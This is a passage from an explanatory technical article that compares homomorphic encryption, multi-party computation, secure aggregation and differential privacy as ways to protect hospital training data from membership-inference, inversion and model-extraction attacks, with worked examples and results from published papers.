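This takes far less computation than running a whole network under encryption. The parts that are slow to compute under encryption, such as activation functions, are in the public network and run at normal speed. The last layer only multiplies encrypted weights by unencrypted numbers and adds the results, so it needs no bootstrapping. The 12,810 weights of the CIFAR-10 classifier would fit in one ciphertext of the kind ReBoot uses. The encrypted step should therefore take a small fraction of the nine seconds per image that Njungle and colleagues needed for a fully encrypted ResNet-20. The scheme also adds no deliberate noise, so it avoids the accuracy loss of DP-SGD.

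Someone who steals the encrypted classifier can read neither its weights nor its outputs, so white-box and black-box attacks both fail unless the thief breaks the encryption. But the key holder can decrypt the weights and run the reconstruction attack, so the key holder must be someone already trusted with the training images. The scheme also does not protect the stored training files, or hide new X-rays from whoever operates the scanner.

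Encryption also makes the classifier less useful. The clinic cannot read a diagnosis without asking the hospital, whereas anyone can use a published DP-SGD model. Outsiders would learn just as little about the training images if the hospital kept an ordinary classifier on its own server and showed nobody else the answers. Encryption lets the hospital keep that secrecy while running the classifier on someone else's machine.

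### When users can read the answers

Most classifiers are only useful if someone other than their owner sees the results. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *Homomorphic encryption (HE)* that HE does not protect an output once someone has decrypted it, and suggests limiting how many queries a user can make.

With reverse homomorphic encryption, such a limit would be essential if the hospital returned exact scores. The score for each class is a weighted sum of features that the clinic can calculate for itself:

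score_c = w_c · φ(x) + b_c

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, each score gives a linear equation with 1,281 unknowns. After seeing the scores for 1,281 sufficiently different images, the clinic could solve for every weight in the last layer and run the white-box attack. The clinic might need more images if the encryption adds small errors to the scores. If the hospital returned only the name of the most likely class, the clinic would need many more queries to recover the weights.

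A limit of 100 queries would stop this calculation, but not membership inference. That attack may need only one query about each patient, so a user could test 100 patients before reaching the limit.

A dishonest operator could also have the scanner replace an image's features with a 1 followed by 1,279 zeros, so that each "score" would be a single weight plus the bias. The hospital would see only a ciphertext that decrypted to ten plausible numbers, and it could not tell how the scanner had produced them. *SONNI*, by Sperling and Kulkarni, describes a related attack on encrypted prediction when a third party's servers do the computing. The paper reports that this attack can steal the model undetected, even when the system uses several encryption keys.

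Some systems let the user see more than the final answer. In *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), the server does the additions and multiplications on encrypted numbers, and the user decrypts the intermediate results to apply the activation function. This avoids replacing ReLU with a polynomial, but the intermediate results could help the user rebuild the model. The server therefore shuffles them into a secret order before sending them. If a layer produces (3, −2, 5), the user might receive (5, 3, −2) and return (5, 3, 0), which the server puts back in order as (3, 0, 5).

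Together, the shuffling and the noise from encryption have a formal DP guarantee, and they are meant to make rebuilding the model about as hard as if the server had run the whole network itself. But the shuffling leaves the final answers unchanged, so if training on a patient's X-ray made the model unusually confident, the user will still see that confidence.

MPC approximates functions such as softmax, so encrypted prediction slightly distorts a model's output probabilities. In *SIGuard* (NDSS 2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues tested whether this accidental distortion hides which records were in the training data, and found that attacks worked about as well as on an unencrypted model.

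In SIGuard, the servers compute noise under MPC and add it to the encrypted probabilities, and the user receives only the noisy version. For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, this reduced membership inference to about the accuracy of random guessing. Computing and adding the noise took 1.1 seconds, on top of 3.3 seconds for the encrypted prediction.

The noise is designed not to reduce the classifier's accuracy, which an attacker may be able to exploit. If the most likely class stays the same, the attacker can ignore the probabilities and use only the labels, as Aerni and colleagues did against the HAMP defence. Even an attack with an average accuracy near 50% could reliably identify a few patients. Noise that preserves every label cannot make an ordinary model differentially private, because the label itself may depend on one patient's X-ray.

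### Encrypting only the layer that leaks most

Keeping a whole network encrypted during training is slow. In *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for the layers that most need encryption. They studied federated learning among hospitals, where each hospital trains a shared model on its own X-rays and sends the new weights to a central server for averaging. In their system, some layers stay encrypted throughout. Each hospital holds a share of the key, and all of them must take part to decrypt anything.

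Mazzone and colleagues trained a separate membership inference attack for each layer to find out which layers leak. The attacker could see the layer's outputs and gradients for a given image, and already knew some of the training data. With equal numbers of members and non-members, random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Attack on the second-to-last layer | Attack on the last layer |
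|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50.81% | 64.49% |
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 55.12% | 90.10% |

Mazzone and colleagues found that attacking several layers together revealed little more than attacking only the last layer. Encrypting just that layer should therefore reduce the attacker's accuracy on MNIST from 64.49% to about 50.81%. The attacker's advantage over random guessing (50%) would fall from 14.49 points to 0.81, which they report as a 17.8-fold reduction in leakage. Training was about four times as fast as with every layer encrypted.

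The ratio is sensitive to small changes because its denominator is so small. If the attack on the second-to-last layer had been right 51.5% of the time, the reduction would have been less than tenfold. The comparison is with ordinary unencrypted training, not with DP-SGD. The MNIST network had hidden layers of only 30 and 20 neurons, and Mazzone and colleagues deliberately trained their models on reduced datasets to make them vulnerable. Even so, the leak became noticeable only after about 90 passes through the data. Stopping earlier might have prevented much of it without any encryption.

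Other attacks depend on other layers. Model inversion generally needs the first layer, which remains readable if the hospitals encrypt only the last. Suppose a hospital sends an update after training on a single image. In a fully connected first layer, the gradient for the weight between pixel k and a neuron is

∂ℓ/∂w_k = x_k · ∂ℓ/∂b

where x_k is the pixel's brightness and b is the neuron's bias. The server can read both gradients, and dividing one by the other gives the exact pixel. Larger batches and several steps between updates make recovery harder because they mix many images together.

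Mazzone and colleagues argue that hiding the first layer blocks three known inversion attacks, but they caution that other attacks might still work. Protecting the MNIST network against both membership inference and inversion would then require encrypting two of its three layers, which would lose some of the speed advantage.

They found no safe choice of layer against property inference, in which an attacker tries to learn a general fact about the training images, such as the race of the people in them. In one experiment with photographs of faces, an attack on the first fully connected layer was right 53% of the time in one training run and 99.9% in another.

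Mazzone and colleagues tested attacks adapted to each layer, but they considered only attackers who follow the protocol and do not manipulate the training. Even such an attacker might be able to work out the encrypted last layer. When a hospital trains on one of its own images, this layer passes back an error, which the hospitals decrypt so that training can continue on the unencrypted layers. In the MNIST network, the error for each image consists of 20 numbers, all of which depend on the last layer's 210 weights and biases. Eleven images would therefore give 220 equations in 210 unknowns. The equations are nonlinear and might be hard to solve, but a strong test of the defence would include an attacker who tries to solve them.

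### Did homomorphic encryption beat DP?

In *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Deep Learning with Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) present D²-MHE, a system for training without a central server. Each participant trains on its own data and repeatedly averages its model with those of its neighbours. A curious neighbour could use the updates it receives to reconstruct someone's images, so D²-MHE encrypts the updates and reveals only their combination. Xu and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They argue that DP, by contrast, does not offer an acceptable balance of accuracy and privacy even at ε = 8.

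Encryption is the better choice for hiding one hospital's update from another, because the other hospital cannot read the update and encryption adds no noise that would harm the model. The combined update is still readable, however, so if only two hospitals contributed to it, collusion can expose a hospital's update.

In this comparison, each hospital adds noise to its updates before sharing them. The DP guarantee then holds against both its neighbours and anyone who later sees the finished model, because it extends to anything computed from the noisy updates (post-processing). D²-MHE does not protect against an attacker who has the finished model, because that model is nearly the same as one from ordinary training.

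DP also requires more noise when there is no trusted server. If 30 hospitals each add enough noise to hide their own updates, the total noise is √30, or about 5.5, times what one trusted server would have to add. De and colleagues got good results at ε = 8 with a trusted server, so poor accuracy without one does not show that this ε is too strict in general.

### What a fair comparison requires

To compare encryption and DP fairly, researchers need to keep four things the same or state them clearly:

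- **The attacker.** If DP has to protect against users of the finished model, the encrypted system must face those users too. Each attack should also be adapted to the defence, as Maciazek and Allison did for DP-SGD by training their shadow models with it.
- **The data.** Both methods should use the same training images, network and public pre-training. DP lost over 30 points with ten images and slightly over 10 with 40, so a result for one size of dataset may not hold for another.
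- **The released output.** A readable model, exact scores, class names and ciphertexts give an attacker very different amounts of information. Both systems should release the same thing to the same people.
- **The guarantee.** The DP result needs a stated ε and δ, and should specify whether they protect an image or a patient. An encrypted system without DP should be listed as having no ε, even if a particular attack fails against it.

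Maciazek and Allison's comparison meets most of these conditions. The attacker and the data are the same, and ε is stated. The released output differs, because the DP-SGD model gives readable answers and the encrypted one does not. The comparison would be fair if the hospital decrypted the encrypted model's answers for users, but the black-box attacks on that model would then be possible again.

A further test could include an ordinary model that the hospital keeps on its own server, to separate the benefit of encryption from the benefit of not publishing the weights. The table shows what information each kind of attacker would have if all three models gave users the same type of answer.

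| Model | Outsider who copies what is on the clinic's machine | User who reads the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the hospital's server | Finds no model there | Same leak as any ordinary model |
| Ordinary, with encrypted weights at the clinic | Gets ciphertexts | Same leak as any ordinary model |
| DP-SGD, with readable weights at the clinic | Gets weights whose leak ε limits | Gets answers whose leak ε limits |

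## What is gained by combining noise with cryptography?

The main gain from combining noise with cryptography is accuracy. Hospitals can train a joint model with little more noise than a trusted server would add, without trusting any server with their data. The extra computing time can be tiny if the cryptography only has to add up the hospitals' contributions, but adding differential privacy to training inside secure multi-party computation has made it 190 times slower.

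### Sending updates instead of images

In federated learning, each hospital trains a shared model on its own X-rays and sends an update, either its new weights or the change from the old ones, to a central server for averaging. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, describe the usual procedure, in which the server starts each round by sending the current weights to some of the participants, known as clients, and then averages their updates, with those from clients with more data counting for more.

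The images never leave the hospital, but an update can reveal them. Dividing one gradient by another recovers pixels only if the network's first layer is fully connected. Gradient matching, a more general attack, also works on other kinds of network. The attacker knows the weights θ the server sent and intercepts the client's gradient g. If the client instead sends new weights after one training step, the attacker can subtract them from θ and divide by the learning rate to get g.

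The attacker can often read the label directly from g. For a single image, the gradient for the bias of class c is p_c − y_c, the predicted probability minus the true label, so only the correct class has a negative gradient. If the model gives an X-ray of an enlarged heart a 30% chance of being "enlarged" and a 70% chance of being "normal", these gradients are −0.7 and 0.7.

To find the image, the attacker starts with random pixels x′, calculates the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them to reduce

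‖∇ℓ(θ; x′, y) − g‖²

This is also gradient descent, but it changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. When the two gradients nearly match, x′ may closely resemble the hospital's X-ray.

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that DP-SGD made the images recovered by the attack much worse and moderately reduced the model's accuracy. A variant that relied on an extra penalty in the loss function kept the model accurate but did not stop the attack.

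### Masks that cancel in the sum

The server needs only the total of the updates, and secure aggregation hides everything else from it. Suppose three hospitals, North, South and East, have updates of 12, 30 and 7, and numbers wrap around from 99 to 0. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random mask that the server doesn't know. One hospital adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts the mask from its own.

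| | Update | North–South mask | North–East mask | South–East mask | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | +64 | +38 | | 14 |
| South | 30 | −64 | | +81 | 47 |
| East | 7 | | −38 | −81 | 88 |
| Total | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

The three messages add up to 149, which wraps around to 49, the correct total. Each message on its own looks like a random number. *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) explains that the hospitals can agree on masks by Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared secret from messages anyone can read. A pair can agree on one short seed and expand it into a separate mask for every weight.

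The total can still leak private information. If North and South share their updates with each other, they can subtract them from the total of 49 to get East's 7. If East takes part in one round but not the next, the difference between the two totals gives the server a rough estimate of East's update. An attacker can also try gradient matching on the combined gradient. The masks also do not protect the finished model against membership inference.

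### One dose of noise for 10,000 clients

DP can limit these leaks, and secure aggregation greatly reduces the noise DP needs. Suppose 10,000 clients each hold a number between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 4 is enough to protect any one of them. Under local DP, the server sees every client's message, so each client must add the full amount of noise. The independent noise partly cancels when the messages are summed, but the noise in the total still has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 4 = 400.

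Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum, so the clients can split the required noise between them. Each of the 10,000 clients adds noise with a standard deviation of 4/√10,000 = 0.04, which gives the sum a noise standard deviation of 4. If each client added the full noise of 4 instead, the figure would be 400. Suppose the clients' true average is 0.05, so that their values sum to 500. Noise of 400 would be nearly as large as that sum, while noise of 4 would be less than 1% of it. *DisAgg* (2026) calls splitting the noise in this way distributed DP.

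Noise of 0.04 barely disguises one client's number, so the client's privacy now also depends on the masks. The DP guarantee holds against the server only as long as nobody can break the cryptography. The ordinary guarantee still holds against someone who sees only the noisy total, even if they have unlimited computing power.

Capano and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with 100 clients per round and δ = 10⁻⁵. The MPC row is for two servers that train on everyone's encrypted data.

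| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted server with all the data | 95.8% | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| Federated, local DP | 39.6% | 63.0% | 69.6% |
| Federated, one dose of noise | 87.1% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| Federated, shared noise, half the clients may collude | 80.0% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Federated, shared noise, all but one may collude | 15.2% | 47.5% | 72.7% |
| MPC, one dose of noise | 95.6% | 96.2% | 96.5% |

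Without DP, ordinary training reached 96.6% and federated learning 92.3%. At ε = 1, one dose of noise therefore lowered the federated model's score by about 5 points, while local DP lowered it by 53.

Companies already combine noise with cryptography. According to Capano and colleagues, Google trains next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard on masked, noisy updates, and Apple uses secure aggregation with DP to learn which scenes people often photograph. An earlier Google system based on local DP failed to detect a signal common to a million users, despite billions of reports.

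### Rounding, dropouts and collusion

Masks need whole numbers, so clients have to round their updates. Rounding changes the distribution of the noise, so a privacy proof that assumes bell-curve noise no longer applies. For example, if a client with a true value of 0 adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 and then rounds to the nearest 0.1, it will send 0 about 79% of the time. Rounding can also make a clipped update slightly longer than the limit C, which the privacy calculation has to allow for.

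A finer scale helps but makes the messages longer. Clients can instead draw whole-number noise from the start. Capano and colleagues favour the Skellam distribution, the difference between two random counts. Adding Skellam noise from many clients gives Skellam noise again, so the privacy of the total is easy to calculate. Whole-number Gaussian noise lacks this property, and in one comparison with 10,000 clients, its bound on the privacy loss was a million times as large. Skellam noise can also match the accuracy of ordinary Gaussian noise with 16-bit numbers.

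Clients can also lose their connection. If East disappears after the hospitals have agreed on masks, the server has 14 + 47 = 61, which still contains the masks 38 and 81. These add up to 119, or 19 after wrapping around. Subtracting 19 from 61 gives 42, the correct total for North and South. The hospitals prepare for this by splitting their secrets into shares and giving them to one another, so that enough remaining hospitals can rebuild the missing masks.

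This recovery step creates a new risk, because a server could falsely report that East had dropped out, obtain its masks, and use them to turn East's 88 back into 7. Protocols can prevent this by giving each client a second, personal mask. The other clients then help the server remove either a client's shared masks or its personal one, never both. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) describes another risk, where so many clients drop out that part of the "total" comes from only one remaining client.

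Clients who drop out take their share of the noise with them, and clients who collude can subtract theirs. To protect the rest, each of n clients has to add noise with variance

σ² / (n − t − s)

where σ² is the variance that the total needs, t is the number of colluding clients and s is the number of dropouts. With 100 clients, allowing for 50 colluders makes the total noise √2 times as large. Allowing for 99 means that every client must add a full dose, as in local DP. (The two rows in the table still differ, so something besides this formula must have affected the accuracy.)

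Cryptography can also prevent each client from knowing what noise it adds. Each client receives several encrypted noise values made by others and uses one of them. This takes extra communication, and the systems that Capano and colleagues reviewed do it only when they add noise once, to a finished model.

### DP-SGD inside MPC

Hospitals can instead send encrypted X-rays to several servers, which run all of DP-SGD under MPC. In the MNIST test, accuracy was within 0.2 points of the trusted server's, and no individual server saw an image, a gradient or the model. The method was also extremely slow when Capano and colleagues timed one batch of 500 images on two servers connected by a local network.

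| Training under MPC | Time per batch |
|---|---|
| Without DP, many images at a time | 6.5 s |
| Without DP, one image at a time | 628 s |
| With DP, each server draws its own noise | 1,237 s |
| With DP, the servers generate the noise jointly | 1,239 s |

At these speeds, one pass through MNIST would take 13 minutes without DP and 41 hours with it. DP needs a separate gradient for each image, so the servers lose the benefit of processing many images together. They also have to clip each gradient, which involves a square root, a division and a comparison on secret numbers. Clipping alone took 719 seconds per batch. Ordinary DP-SGD software has shortcuts that avoid much of this work, but Capano and colleagues found none for MPC.

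Approximations in the clipping step can break the privacy guarantee. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Private, Efficient, and Accurate* that a small error may leave a gradient unclipped. Suppose the limit is 1 and a gradient's length is 1.02. The servers should multiply the gradient by 0.98, but if they approximate this factor as 1.01, they will conclude that the gradient is short enough and leave it alone. Ruan and colleagues designed a different calculation of the inverse square root to deal with this problem.

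The noise itself can come from three sources:

- **Each server.** Every server draws noise and adds it to its own shares. If either of two servers might subtract its part, both must add a full dose, which makes the total √2 times as large. In the MNIST test this lowered accuracy by at most half a point.
- **A helper.** A separate server draws the noise and sends it in encrypted form. It must never see the noisy result, because it could subtract the noise.
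- **A joint calculation.** The servers combine their random bits into two secret numbers u and v between 0 and 1, then compute √(−2 ln u) · cos(2πv) under MPC. The result follows a bell curve, and no server knows its value.

The joint calculation took 2.9 seconds per batch, compared with 0.005 seconds for drawing noise locally. That hardly matters when a batch takes 20 minutes, but it would raise a federated training step from 0.25 to 3.1 seconds. Whole-number noise is slower still. The usual methods draw values until one passes a test, and the number of attempts can reveal the noise, so the servers always have to run a fixed, large number of attempts.

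None of the 22 combined systems in the survey runs DP-SGD on a pooled dataset under homomorphic encryption (HE). Adding noise to a ciphertext is easy, but clipping would again be the hard part because HE would have to use polynomials to approximate the square root, division and comparison involved.

Training fewer weights reduces both the accuracy lost to differential privacy's noise and the computation that MPC needs. In Ruan and colleagues' system, each party turns its images into features on its own computers. The parties also train small local models with DP-SGD and combine them to give the joint model a good starting point. They then only need MPC to train a simple classifier on the features.

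The system reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 in 7 minutes with one MPC program and 55 minutes with another. CRYPTGPU, which trained a deep network without DP, needed more than 16 hours to reach the same accuracy. The system is faster because it trains a smaller model. The result assumes that fewer than half of the parties collude and that all of them follow the protocol.

### Adding noise only when someone looks

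*Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection and Availability* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the model weights encrypted throughout federated training. The server adds noise only to a copy that clients will decrypt, either to check progress or to release the final model. Training continues from the noise-free encrypted weights. In the DP-only method used for comparison, each client adds noise in every round, and the next round starts from the noisy average.

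They tested both methods on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in 62 classes, with 100 writers as clients and five taking part in each round. The table shows results after 500 rounds, with noise added to the encrypted model only at release.

| | Test loss | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise, DP only | 1.00 | 9.13 |
| Less noise, with HE | 0.86 | 6.02 |
| More noise, DP only | 2.37 | 7.26 |
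| More noise, with HE | 1.09 | 4.32 |

The results are reported as losses, not accuracies. A loss of 1.09 means the model typically gives the correct character a probability of about 34%, compared with 9% for a loss of 2.37. With less noise, checking the encrypted model after every round raised the estimated ε from 6.02 to 8.43, which is still below the DP-only figure.

These values of ε are estimates from membership inference attacks, so a stronger attack could raise them. The published training procedures also have no clipping step, so the noise cannot guarantee any particular ε. The experiment suggests that HE can improve the balance between noise and accuracy, but the released model lacks the kind of guarantee DP-SGD provides.

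The experiment also doesn't show how much encryption would slow training. Estimating ε took 4,000 training runs, so Yıldırım and colleagues trained on unencrypted data and separately simulated the errors that HE would introduce. These errors made little difference to the loss after the early rounds. They cite an earlier system that took up to a week to train one network on CIFAR-10 under HE. All 100 clients would also have to take part in every decryption.

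The main version of the method assumes that the server does not collude, because the server knows the noise and could subtract it. Alternatively, all 100 clients can supply encrypted noise. If 99 of them colluded with the server, the only noise they could not subtract would be the honest client's share, which has a hundredth of the intended variance.

### Using noise to avoid encrypted work

DP can also reduce the computing overhead of encryption by allowing some results to be decrypted early. *Practical, Private Assurance of the Value of Collaboration via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Asghar, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) considers two parties who want to know whether pooling their data would improve a model. For example, hospital North has a model and can see hospital South's X-rays, but South wants to keep its diagnoses secret. The method uses label DP, so it protects only the diagnoses.

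In the last layer, the gradient depends on the diagnoses only through the difference between each predicted probability and the true label. North can calculate everything else from readable numbers. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. North uses South's encrypted labels to calculate the missing part of the gradient.
2. North adds encrypted DP noise that South has prepared, and a random number that only North knows.
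3. South decrypts the result and sends it back.
4. North subtracts its random number and continues training on readable numbers.

If the missing part is 12, the noise is 3 and North's random number is 70, South sees their sum, 85, and North subtracts 70 to get 15. South learns nothing about the model, and North gets only a noisy gradient. Without the noise, North could learn about individual diagnoses from the exact gradients, so the hospitals would have to keep the rest of the training encrypted.

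On a set of 16,680 Android programs, some of them malicious, accuracy was 85.7% with the first party's data alone and 94.7% with the combined data. The protected method reached 92.4% at a stated ε of 1. It took 23 hours, plus about 60 hours to encrypt noise that the second party could prepare in advance. The same software took 10 minutes without protection.

The method did badly on CIFAR-10. A simple network scored 30.3% with the first party's data alone and 47.5% with both parties' data. The protected method scored 17.1% at ε = 1 and 22.8% at ε = 10. Handing over the labels after applying randomised response, which needs no encryption, gave 19.7% and 46.1%. Asghar and colleagues measured the CIFAR-10 accuracy without encryption because they estimated that a full run would take 27 days, plus 457 days to encrypt the noise.

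The ε values for the two methods are on different scales, so equal values do not mean equal protection. Asghar and colleagues use a measure designed for Gaussian noise, on which a value of 1 corresponds to an ordinary ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The ε for randomised response is on the ordinary scale.

Some secure aggregation protocols use the same noise for encryption and DP. Their masks come from equations with small random errors, like those that protect the key in HE. Decryption normally removes such errors, but Capano and colleagues describe a protocol from 2022 that leaves them in the total. Its designers chose errors large enough to hide one client's contribution, so clients don't need to add separate DP noise.
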